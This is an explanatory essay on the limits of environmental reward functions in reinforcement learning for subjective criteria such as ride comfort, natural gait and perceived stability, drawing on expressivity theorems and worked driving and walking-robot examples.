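# The limits of environmental reward for comfort, naturalness and perceived stability

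## What an environmental reward is and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a running score. Engineers use it to train robots to walk and grasp, and cars to drive in simulation. A computer usually calculates the score by applying a formula to the state of the program's surroundings, such as how far the car has travelled or whether the gripper holds the block. But people also care about how a car's or robot's behaviour feels or looks to someone, such as whether the ride is comfortable, the gait is natural or the machine seems steady. These qualities are hard to put into a formula for several different reasons, which don't amount to a proof that it can never be done. Distinguishing those reasons requires a few terms.

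### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a car might be its position, speed and distance to other vehicles. The agent picks an action, such as a brake pressure. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Learning means changing the policy so that later trajectories collect more reward.

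"More" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) gives two uses for the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it favours policies that reach their goals sooner. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ at 1, delay does not reduce the reward's value, so an agent in a small grid with a prize at one end has no guidance about which way to step, since either step leads to the prize eventually.

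Most work also assumes that the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A penalty for the third hard brake in a minute is not Markov unless the state includes a count of recent hard brakes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) defend this restriction partly on the practical grounds that the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, which makes a reward that depends on the whole history hard to learn from.

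### Who writes the reward

An environmental reward is a number that a computer calculates at each step from what the simulator or sensors record, using a rule that designers fix in advance, with no person judging. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows the reward arriving from the environment along with the observations. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that an outside critic able to send the right signal rarely exists, so designers build the critic along with the rest of the agent. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, adds that in real applications the designer often needs a subject expert.

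People mostly design reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% reported using trial and error for their most recent reward function. The researchers also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, where it had to keep itself fed and could eat only when it was not thirsty. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one the task called for, partly because they tended to grade each state and action on its merits, while the algorithm adds the grades up. A modest bonus for not being thirsty seems harmless, but over a run of 200 steps it can add up to so much that the agent earns the most reward by standing at the water and drinking.

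Language models now write some reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts the reward as a Python function, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it, and the language model revises the draft based on the result. The final function is still an environmental reward, usually a weighted sum of a few recorded quantities.

A person's rating carries information that no sensor provides. In TAMER, an older method that *CueLearner* (2025) describes, a human trainer gives the agent a good-or-bad signal and the software estimates what the trainer would reward. But people cannot reliably supply real-valued reward labels, according to *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and *CueLearner* notes that they find it easier to compare two clips than to score one. Abel and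 colleagues also cite a finding by MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current state. A trainer could praise a stop early on but give the same stop no reward a week later, having come to expect it. A reward model falls between environmental reward and direct human ratings. Engineers fit a function to human judgements and use it as the reward, so the computer supplies a number at every step using a rule shaped by those judgements.

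### Two jobs for one number

Abel and colleagues follow Sorg in distinguishing two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it provides the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn the task efficiently. In their example, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, will maximise whatever reward she writes. The reward fulfils the first role well if the returns rank Bob's possible behaviours as Alice would. The second role concerns how long Bob takes to find a highly ranked behaviour, and Abel and colleagues set it aside.

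In chess, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss states the task exactly, but as Sorg says, the feedback is very sparse, and a learner can make little use of it. A sparse reward is zero or constant on almost every step. Adding points for capturing the opposing queen turns the chess reward into a shaped reward, which is a hand-written reward with extra terms for guidance. This gives the agent something to learn from in mid-game, although capturing the queen was never the designer's goal in itself.

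Using the same reward function to evaluate an agent and to guide its learning is a convention. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) describe this as confounding evaluation with guidance, and they let the designer judge the agent by one reward while the agent learns from another. They list as one result that this separation helps only limited agents, because an agent with unlimited capability in its environment would do just as well learning from the designer's own reward.

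Real agents are far from that. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares several rewards on a single task. With the original reward, which was nonzero in only one place, the agent needed 20,570 training episodes to reach 95% of the attainable value. With a shaped version, built by a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, it needed 15. Because the task was the same, the whole difference lies in the reward's second job.

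Most shaping comes without such a guarantee. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns points for touching the ball might learn to touch it, back off and touch it again, and ignore the match. The extra term makes learning easier but defines the task less accurately.

### A car that has to stop

The first job can go wrong even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must stop at a line 50 m ahead. The reward is +1 when the car comes to rest at the line and 0 at every other moment.

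A car that brakes evenly from speed v needs a deceleration of v²/2d to stop within distance d. At 15 m/s, braking over the full 50 m requires 225/100 = 2.25 m/s² and takes 15/2.25 = 6.67 seconds. If the car instead holds full speed for 30 m, which takes 2 seconds, and brakes over the last 20 m, it needs a deceleration of 225/40, or about 5.6 m/s², more than half the acceleration of gravity. The braking takes 2.67 seconds, and the whole manoeuvre takes 4.67 seconds.

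| | Even braking | Coasting 30 m, then braking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration while braking | 2.25 m/s² | 5.6 m/s² |
| Time until the car is at rest | 6.67 s | 4.67 s |
| Return without a discount | 1 | 1 |
| Return with a discount of 0.9 per second | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Discounted return with a penalty on deceleration | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Without a discount, the two stops score the same, and the agent has no reason to choose the gentle one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a general warning sign, because a reward that omits an outcome is the same whether or not that outcome occurs. Its example is a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger experience, and which may therefore learn to drive with high acceleration and high jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

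With a discount, indifference turns into a preference for the harsher stop, because it ends sooner. The designer didn't ask for hard braking and may not have wanted speed either. For tasks that end, such as a drive, Knox and colleagues take the undiscounted sum as the correct statement of the problem. They note that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway, because it helps deep reinforcement learning to work. A discount that engineers choose to help learning can therefore change the problem being solved without anyone noticing.

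A formula can still reward gentle braking. If the reward also subtracts 0.004 times the square of the deceleration for every second of braking, under the same discount, the even stop scores higher, at 0.40 against 0.37. But coasting for 10 m and then braking at 2.8 m/s² scores 0.41, and with another weight some other stop would score highest. Finding out which stop passengers would choose, and whether the square of the deceleration is the right thing to penalise, requires evidence about passengers. The penalty is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the criterion that the designer wants.

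### Four meanings of "cannot be encoded"

A ride is comfortable to the extent that the person inside feels physically at ease. A robot or animated figure moves naturally if an observer finds that it moves as they would expect a person or animal to. The raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged whether a robot had done its task in the way they expected. Perceived stability is how steady and under control a machine feels to someone who rides, operates or watches it, whatever its measured margin against tipping over. All three criteria are subjective, meaning that whether a behaviour satisfies them depends on a person's experience or judgement.

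Someone who says that an environmental reward cannot encode such a criterion could mean any of four things.

It may be impossible to express the criterion as a scalar reward. If so, no way of assigning one number to each step gives returns that rank behaviours as the passenger ranks them. This is a mathematical claim, and it contradicts the reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that maximising the expected sum of such numbers can capture any goal. If the claim is true, even a designer who knew everything about the passenger could not write a scalar reward that matched the passenger's ranking.

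The criterion may instead be unobservable, meaning that a suitable number exists but the computer's records do not determine it. For example, a log of wheel speeds does not show how nauseated the passenger is. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* constructs the extreme case, in which two hypotheses about what is valuable lead to exactly the same observations but call for different actions, so no amount of experience can settle which action the agent should take. Comfort is unlikely to be that hard to infer, because a car records its own accelerations, but experiments are needed to find out how much those reveal.

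A third possibility is that the recorded quantities would suffice, but the criterion is hard to write down because nobody knows the rule that connects them to the judgement. Sorg imagines a designer who rewards a car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then has to consider speeding, switching lanes too often and driving on the shoulder. The car will drive on the shoulder if the reward doesn't penalise it. Deciding how large each penalty should be is just as hard. Abel and colleagues repeat a remark by Littman and others about the difficulty of putting a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. Even a designer who knows exactly what behaviour to ask for may not know which reward values will produce it. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) gives this difficulty as a reason for turning to other forms of human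 feedback.

Finally, the reward may give feedback on the criterion too rarely. For example, an agent could receive +1 at the end of a half-hour drive if the car's deceleration never exceeded some limit, and 0 otherwise. This may be a good definition of a gentle drive, but an untrained agent will exceed the limit on nearly every run, receive 0, and learn nothing about which of its several hundred uses of the brake was too hard.

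If a criterion is inexpressible, unobservable or badly written, the returns rank behaviours wrongly. Longer training or a better algorithm then brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour, such as stopping the car late. If the problem is rarity, the returns still rank behaviours correctly, but the agent learns slowly.

A passenger can find it hard to tell a flawed reward from unfinished learning, because an agent that has not finished learning also brakes badly. To separate them, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward encourages the behaviour and more training will not remove it. This is true of the late stop, which has a return of 0.61, against 0.50 for the corrected version. If the late stop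 had the lower return, the fault would lie with the learning.

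## Whether a single number per step can express such preferences

A designer who knew exactly how a passenger ranks every possible ride would still have to turn that ranking into one number per step. Several theorems published since 2021 mostly answer whether this is always possible. An ordinary reward cannot express some preferences. In most of the cases that matter for comfort, this is because the reward has no memory, and adding memory fixes the problem; fewer failures come from the reward being a single number.

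### The reward hypothesis and its critics

The optimistic view, known as the reward hypothesis, is that maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha traces it to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, propose that intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, arises from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward for the final result alone and came up with new openings. They keep this larger claim separate from Sutton's hypothesis, but they also assert that scalar rewards are very expressive and can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and an aversion to risk. For goals of the "I'll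 know it when I see it" kind, they suggest feedback from people, such as a thumbs-up or a questionnaire. They count those people as part of the agent's environment, so they treat this feedback as a reward like any other. The reward is still a scalar, but it now depends on a person's judgement, so a computer can't calculate it by a fixed rule alone.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent with several conflicting objectives needs a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. They grant that a designer can add up speed and comfort with weights, but weighted sums cannot pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose a passenger scores three rides for speed and then comfort. The fast, rough ride gets (1, 0), the slow, smooth ride gets (0, 1), and a compromise gets (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on comfort,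 the fast ride scores w, the slow ride scores 1 − w, and the compromise always scores 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even though many passengers would.

This is a good objection to weighted sums but a weaker one to scalar rewards in general. The designer doesn't have to build the reward from those two scores, and a function that directly rewards the compromise would select it. In the example, a car that chooses between the two extreme rides by coin toss averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats the compromise on average, but a passenger who takes the trip only once still gets one of the extremes.

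Vamplew and colleagues also say that no scalar can represent lexicographic preferences, such as "comfort first, and speed only to break ties". This is true if comfort varies continuously. But if passengers can distinguish only ten levels of comfort, the designer can number the levels 1 to 10, add a speed bonus that is always less than 1, and correctly rank any rides whose outcomes are certain.

Their remaining arguments concern convenience more than possibility. An agent that learns about speed and comfort separately can adapt almost at once when the passenger starts to feel ill and the priorities change, which an agent trained only on the total cannot do. They also argue that animals handle pain and hunger through separate systems because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. This is evidence about how animals evolved, and it doesn't show that a single number could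 not have worked.

### Three ways to state a task

The dispute is hard to settle while "goal" stays vague. Abel and colleagues defined three kinds of task that a designer might have in mind. The first is a set of acceptable policies, such as several driving styles, with all others unacceptable. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which ranks some driving styles above others and can leave pairs unranked. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories, which ranks individual rides. A Markov reward expresses a task in a given environment if the policies' expected returns from the starting state, or the trajectories' returns, meet all of the designer's requirements.

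They prove (Theorem 4.1) that for each of the three meanings, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward can rank these four above all the others. If going up and going right are both optimal in one square, they stay optimal there whatever the agent does in the next square, so a zigzag earns as much reward as a straight line.

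The proof is short for a loop with two states, and a crude walking robot makes a suitable loop. In state L the left foot is about to step, and in state R the right foot is. Each time, the robot takes a long stride (action 1) or a short one (action 2), and either way the other foot steps next. Write V₁₂ for the return, starting from L, of the policy that takes long strides with the left foot and short ones with the right, and likewise for the other three policies. Because the feet alternate, a policy with action i in L and action j in R has the return

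Vᵢⱼ = r(L,i) + γr(R,j) + γ²r(L,i) + γ³r(R,j) + … = [r(L,i) + γr(R,j)] / (1 − γ²)

The return is one part that depends only on the left stride plus another that depends only on the right. Adding the two mixed policies therefore uses exactly the same four rewards as adding the two uniform ones:

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both mixed policies beat both uniform policies, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues use this case, in which Alice wants the agent to take each action in exactly one state. The reverse is also impossible, which is more worrying for a robot that should walk naturally. The uniform policies produce even gaits and the mixed ones produce limps, so no Markov reward on these two states can rank both even gaits above both limps.

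To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled tasks at random. Most of their environments had four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the rest and did not have to be equally good. So inexpressible tasks are not rare, at least among random ones. But people's preferences about a ride are not random sets of policies, so the sampling can't show how often real preferences are inexpressible.

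The check is useful because it either returns a reward that expresses the task or establishes that none exists. It does this by setting up the task as a system of linear constraints and solving for the rewards. In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid past a fire while slipping sideways 35% of the time, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. The algorithm found a scalar reward that expressed this task, and an agent trained on it quickly learned an acceptable policy. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire didn't capture the same caution and led to slightly different behaviour.

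### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked what conditions preferences must meet for a Markov reward to express them. They start from a person's preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery gives each possible history a probability. The first four of their conditions, or axioms, come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

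| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B. |
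| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. |

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, together with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents them. Whether a single number per step can express passengers' preferences, given such a discount, therefore depends on whether those preferences satisfy each axiom.

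Completeness fails if a passenger cannot compare a comfortable slow ride with a rough fast one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent passenger would take the fast ride once it became a minute shorter, while a passenger who cannot compare the two would still be unable to. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats this as a real restriction on the goals a reward can encode, and gives the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may share no common measure. For comfort the harm looks small, because the car has to drive somehow, and a reward can often match every comparison the passenger does make and add others where the passenger makes none.

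Transitivity is more likely to fail, because people cannot feel small differences. Suppose there are a hundred rides, each a few seconds faster and very slightly rougher than the one before. A passenger choosing between neighbouring rides feels no difference in roughness and takes the faster one, but would choose the first ride over the hundredth. These choices form a cycle, which no set of numbers can reproduce. Bowling and colleagues hold that a coherent goal cannot contain a cycle, and that people's inconsistent choices are a separate matter from their goals. If so, the designer has to decide which of the passenger's choices to trust, presumably those where the difference is large enough to feel.

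Independence can fail when someone sets a limit on an average. Suppose a taxi operator wants the fastest service whose average discomfort is at most 5 on a ten-point scale. Driving style A takes 20 minutes with a discomfort of 5, and style B takes 15 minutes with a discomfort of 7. The operator prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose half of all trips use a quiet route that takes 30 minutes with a discomfort of 1, regardless of driving style. The service then averages 25 minutes with a discomfort of 3 under A, and 22.5 minutes with a discomfort of 4 under B. Both are within the limit, so the operator now prefers B because it is faster. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of the same kind and show that such constraints can also break continuity.

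Apart from limits of that sort, continuity is plausible for comfort. It would fail for a passenger who wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-million chance of a jolt to save ten minutes. People talk this way about deaths, but rarely about jolts.

The fifth axiom is the one that comfort is most likely to break. Under it, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

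Suppose a passenger would accept up to a one-in-three chance of two jolts in a row to avoid one certain jolt. If a smooth ride is worth 0 and a single jolt −1, two jolts are worth −3, so the second is twice as bad as the first. A Markov reward without a discount gives two jolts −2, because it assigns −1 to each jolt whenever it occurs. Discounting reduces the second jolt's penalty, which moves the total further from −3. No Markov reward on those steps can therefore represent the preferences of a passenger who minds a jolt more after an earlier one.

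### Giving the reward a memory

Bowling and colleagues also show how much survives when only the fifth axiom fails. The first four guarantee a utility u for every history, and the reward for a new step can then be the change in utility that the step brings about:

reward for step t after history h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

The intermediate utilities cancel over a whole ride, so the rewards add up to the utility of the ride. For the passenger above, the reward is −1 for the first jolt and −2 for the second, which totals −3. A scalar reward can therefore express every preference that satisfies the first four axioms, as long as the reward may depend on the past.

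In practice, the designer stores the relevant part of the past in the state, a technique called state augmentation. If the state includes a marker showing that a jolt has already occurred, then a reward of −1 for a jolt without the marker and −2 for a jolt with it depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov again. The agent must also observe the marker, or it cannot learn to drive more gently after the first jolt.

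The same repair works for the limping robot. The designer adds the length of the last stride to the state and subtracts 1 whenever the next stride differs from it. Both even gaits then have a return of 0, and both limps have a negative return. A real robot may not need this repair, because its state usually includes its joint angles, and the position of the trailing foot shows how long the last stride was. The impossibility proof applied to a state that recorded only which leg was due to step. Whether a preference counts as Markov therefore depends on both the preference and what the designer includes in the state.

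Adding memory to the state quickly increases the number of possible states. Ten extra yes-or-no markers multiply it by 1,024, and a record of the entire history soon becomes unmanageable. The designer therefore has to know which parts of the past affect how a ride feels, such as the time since the last jolt or the worst jolt so far, and no theorem identifies them.

Memory also resolves a disagreement about risk. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, appear to prove the opposite. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount of at least 0.5, if two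 Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A second Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the first one's returns with such a curve applied.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments but set it aside, since using it takes detailed knowledge of the environment. In a tree, only one route leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole past, as it does under full augmentation. Often the state needs only a running total, not the whole past. If it includes the reward collected so far, the designer can make the new reward at each step the change in that total's logarithm, with no discount. Silver and colleagues are therefore right when rewards can depend on such a total, and Skalse and Abate are right otherwise.

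### The fastest ride that stays comfortable enough

Many people would describe a good taxi ride as the fastest one that is comfortable enough. Skalse and Abate study this kind of preference, with one reward for comfort and another for speed. Any policy whose expected comfort reaches a threshold ranks above every policy that falls short. Policies that reach the threshold rank by speed alone, and the others rank by comfort alone.

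By their Theorem 1, a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of them. This is because expected return is a sum over state-action pairs of each pair's reward multiplied by the policy's expected discounted number of visits to it. A rule that depends only on expected comfort and expected speed must rank two policies equally if they match on both. A single reward that preserves all those ties has to be a weighted sum of the comfort and speed rewards.

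The threshold rule is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, because only comfort counts below the threshold and only speed counts above it. Skalse and Abate list the exceptions, in which the threshold makes no difference: the two rewards rank all policies identically, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it.

This is the strongest case for blaming scalar form, but it depends heavily on the threshold applying to expected comfort, the average over many rides. A fleet operator might think that way, but a passenger more likely wants no violent braking on this ride. A designer can write that preference as an ordinary Markov reward. Suppose no ride takes longer than 60 minutes, and the reward is −1 per minute and −100 each time the deceleration exceeds a set limit, without a discount. A ride that respects the limit scores −60 or better, and a ride that breaks it scores below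 −100, so every acceptable ride scores higher than every unacceptable one, and the fastest acceptable ride scores highest. If the passenger will tolerate three hard brakes but not a fourth, the state must include a count of hard brakes.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent must still trade comfort against time. With those numbers, it will accept up to a 1% risk of one hard brake to save a minute. Few passengers would reject every such trade-off, though some might want a different exchange rate. How designers choose these weights is a separate practical problem.

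### Feeling steady and being able to fall

Perceived stability raises a difficulty that comfort does not, since a person on a machine that has never tipped over may still feel unsafe because it could have. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this sort modal because they depend on what is possible and not only on what happens. Their example is an instruction that the agent always be *able* to return to its starting point, even if it never does.

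They prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies just as the modal task does. For a balancing robot on a known floor, the designer can work out in advance which states a push would topple it from, and penalise those states. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the task's reference to possibility makes no difference to how it ranks policies. On a wet floor or with a heavier load, the robot can fall from different states, so the old penalties apply to the wrong ones. Abel and colleagues similarly show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

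Skalse and Abate conclude that rewards largely fail to capture modal tasks, since the point of reinforcement learning is to work in unknown environments. That conclusion seems too strong for a robot whose designer knows its mass and dimensions. If the robot can measure the floor's grip and its load, the designer can also add both to the state and make the penalty depend on them. Skalse and Abate also outline a method in which the agent learns to estimate what it could do from each state and uses those estimates in its reward, which is still a single number.

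### One best policy, or an order over all of them

Despite these impossibility results, Skalse and Abate observe that a Markov reward can make any stationary deterministic policy optimal, meaning any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. If the one ideal way for a car to drive is such a policy, this reward specifies it exactly, even if the reasons for calling it ideal are subjective.

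The recipe extends to a set of policies if the designer can list the permitted actions for each state separately and accept every combination of them. "Always move in the same direction" fails this test because going up or right is acceptable in any square, but going up in some squares and right in others is not.

This is less helpful than it sounds, for two reasons. The designer would need to know the ideal action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. Agents trained on complicated tasks also rarely reach the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training actually produces. Suppose a car makes one decision per second on a half-hour ride and gets −1 for each action that isn't ideal. A car that brakes slightly too lightly at all 1,800 steps gets −1,800, while a car that drives ideally except for one needless emergency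 stop gets −1. The reward has the right optimal policy but ranks these two cars the wrong way round. This is why Skalse and Abate define a task as an ordering of all policies, and why many more tasks are inexpressible under their definition.

One of Abel and colleagues' examples only appears to contradict the permissive result. In a two-state environment, Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the starting state and action 1 in the other. This policy is stationary and deterministic, but no Markov reward makes it the only optimal one, because an agent following it never reaches the second state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states behaves identically and earns the same return from the start. The 0-and-−1 recipe does make Alice's policy optimal, but not uniquely so unless returns from the unreached state also count. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming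 that policies with the same distribution of histories are equally good. This is surely right for a criterion that depends on experience, since a passenger cannot feel what the car would have done in a situation that never arises.

### How much rests on the single number

A vector of rewards would not have been a good fix for the limp, because the reward would still have lacked a record of the previous stride. A designer could count long strides separately for each foot and penalise the difference between the two expected counts. This non-linear rule ranks both even gaits above both limps. But a robot that chose every stride by tossing a coin would also have equal expected counts, so it would lurch about without penalty.

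A single number per step fails to capture a narrower set of preferences: limits on averages across many rides, strict priorities that hold whatever the probabilities, and values that a person truly cannot compare. A fleet operator may well have such preferences, and the multi-objective methods that Vamplew and colleagues favour would then be the right tool. A passenger judging a single ride mostly doesn't have them. If that passenger's preferences are consistent and the state records the relevant parts of the past, some scalar reward will rank rides as the passenger does.

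Bowling and colleagues' theorem establishes only that a reward exists, which is a weak result. It derives the utility from the person's preferences over every possible lottery, which it takes as given. It also matters whose observations make up the histories, because a designer may observe things that the agent does not. The claim that comfort cannot be a scalar reward is therefore mostly false mathematically, but a designer with a log of accelerations and no access to the passenger's preferences may still be unable to write the reward down.

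## What makes a criterion subjective, and why sensors miss it

Even a complete record of a car's accelerations during a ride may not show whether the passenger was comfortable, because comfort depends partly on the passenger. How far this limits an environmental reward depends on what "subjective" means, since people also use the word for criteria that are only vague, unmeasured, disputed or complicated.

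### A definition from philosophy

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it is a matter of how people respond. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, credits the term to Mark Johnston and uses red as the standard example: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general form, a disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. Applied to criteria for behaviour, this gives a definition:

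A criterion is subjective if what makes a behaviour meet it, for a given person under given conditions, is that the behaviour would produce a certain experience or judgement in that person.

The last clause excludes properties that people merely detect. As Yates (2008) explains in *Response-Dependence*, it is also true that something is square if and only if it would look square to people who can see it properly. But those people are recognising a shape that the object has regardless of how it looks, whereas how a thing looks settles whether it is red. Comfort is like redness because it depends on how the ride feels to passengers, while the radius of a car's turn is like squareness because a passenger's estimate doesn't change it.

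The definition also needs conditions that the designer can state independently of the observers' answers. Yates points out that almost any property passes the test if "normal" observers are defined as the ones who get the right answer. A designer who wants rides that feel comfortable to a normal passenger therefore has to say who counts as normal, perhaps a healthy adult who faces forward and isn't reading. Otherwise the designer could dismiss anyone who feels ill as abnormal.

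People's responses can also change. Yates considers surgery that swaps everyone's experiences of red and green overnight, and asks whether grass would then be red. Some philosophers avoid concluding that it would by tying the definition of red to people as they actually are now. For comfort, the later responses should surely count. If passengers get used to brisk driving, it has become comfortable for them, and a reward the designer fixed before the change is out of date.

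### Criteria that are difficult in other ways

Winning at chess is not subjective, because the rules determine what checkmate is, even if both players misread the board. Who would win from a given position with perfect play is usually too complex for a person to work out, but it doesn't depend on anyone's response either. A room's temperature can be unmeasured, described vaguely as "about 20 °C", or disputed by two people who guess 18 and 21 °C. A thermometer and an agreed margin would settle all three problems, but not whether the room is comfortably warm. Two people can disagree about that and both be right about their own comfort.

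Pain is the clearest case of a subjective criterion. In the notes to its 2020 definition, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes pain as always a personal experience that nobody can infer from activity in sensory neurons alone. Even a sensor on the nerves could therefore not show by itself whether a person is in pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, criticise the definition for linking pain to tissue damage while allowing exceptions, but their objection also starts from a person who reports pain when an observer can find no damage.

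A subjective criterion can still involve facts. If a passenger felt sick during a ride, that is as much a fact as the car's speed, but it is a fact about the passenger as well as the car.

The smoothness of a turn can be an objective or a subjective criterion. If "smooth" means that jerk stays below some limit, a computer can check it from the log. If it means that the turn looks smooth, it depends on the people watching, and a turn with little jerk might still look abrupt to someone at the kerb. A designer who rewards low jerk to get smooth-looking turns is therefore using it as a proxy for how the turn looks.

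### Why a camera can detect red

A criterion can be response-dependent and still be measurable by sensors. Redness depends on how things look to people, yet a camera can detect it. On the account Pettit defends, "red" can name a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects different wavelengths, and it names that property because it makes things look red to us. People settle on one property by coordinating. When two people disagree about a colour, they look for something distorting one person's view, such as tinted light, and discount that view.

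If one passenger feels ill and another enjoys the same ride, people don't conclude that one of them is mistaken about its comfort. So there may be no single physical property of rides that a sensor could measure as comfort. How much people differ is an empirical question, and if they all responded alike, a formula could in principle predict comfort as reliably as a camera identifies red.

### Two passengers and one log

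The argument against an environmental reward for comfort has three premises:

1. An environmental reward is a function of the recorded history, so identical records get identical rewards.
2. Two people can experience the same recorded histories so differently that they rank them in opposite orders.
3. A reward is right for a person only if it ranks rides as that person does.

Therefore, no reward computed from that record is right for both people. The second premise has to be about rankings, because a difference in experience is not enough. If one passenger rates every ride two points higher than the other, the same function can still rank the rides correctly for both.

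Suppose two passengers, equally common among a taxi's customers, rate a brisk ride and a gentle one out of ten.

| | Passenger A | Passenger B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk ride | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Gentle ride | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Each passenger's preferred ride | 8 | 6 | 7 |

A car that maximises the average rating will drive everyone gently and average 5.5. Matching rides to passengers would raise the average to 7. Only A loses from the gentle policy, rating the ride 5 instead of 8, because B already gets the ride they prefer. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to both passengers, which is a separate problem with combining different people's judgements.

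The general result is a standard one in statistics. Let X be the record of a ride, Y the rating that a passenger gives it, and f(X) any prediction of the rating from the record. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The second part is zero when f(X) equals E[Y | X], the average rating among rides with that record, so this conditional mean is the best possible prediction. The first part is the spread of ratings among rides with identical records, and no choice of f can reduce it because it doesn't contain f.

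In the example, the ratings have a variance of 9 for the brisk ride and 0.25 for the gentle one. If half the rides are of each kind, the average variance is 4.625, which is the error that remains even if we know everything about how the car drove. The variance of all four ratings together is 4.6875, so that knowledge removes only about 1% of the uncertainty. Also knowing who was in the car would remove the rest.

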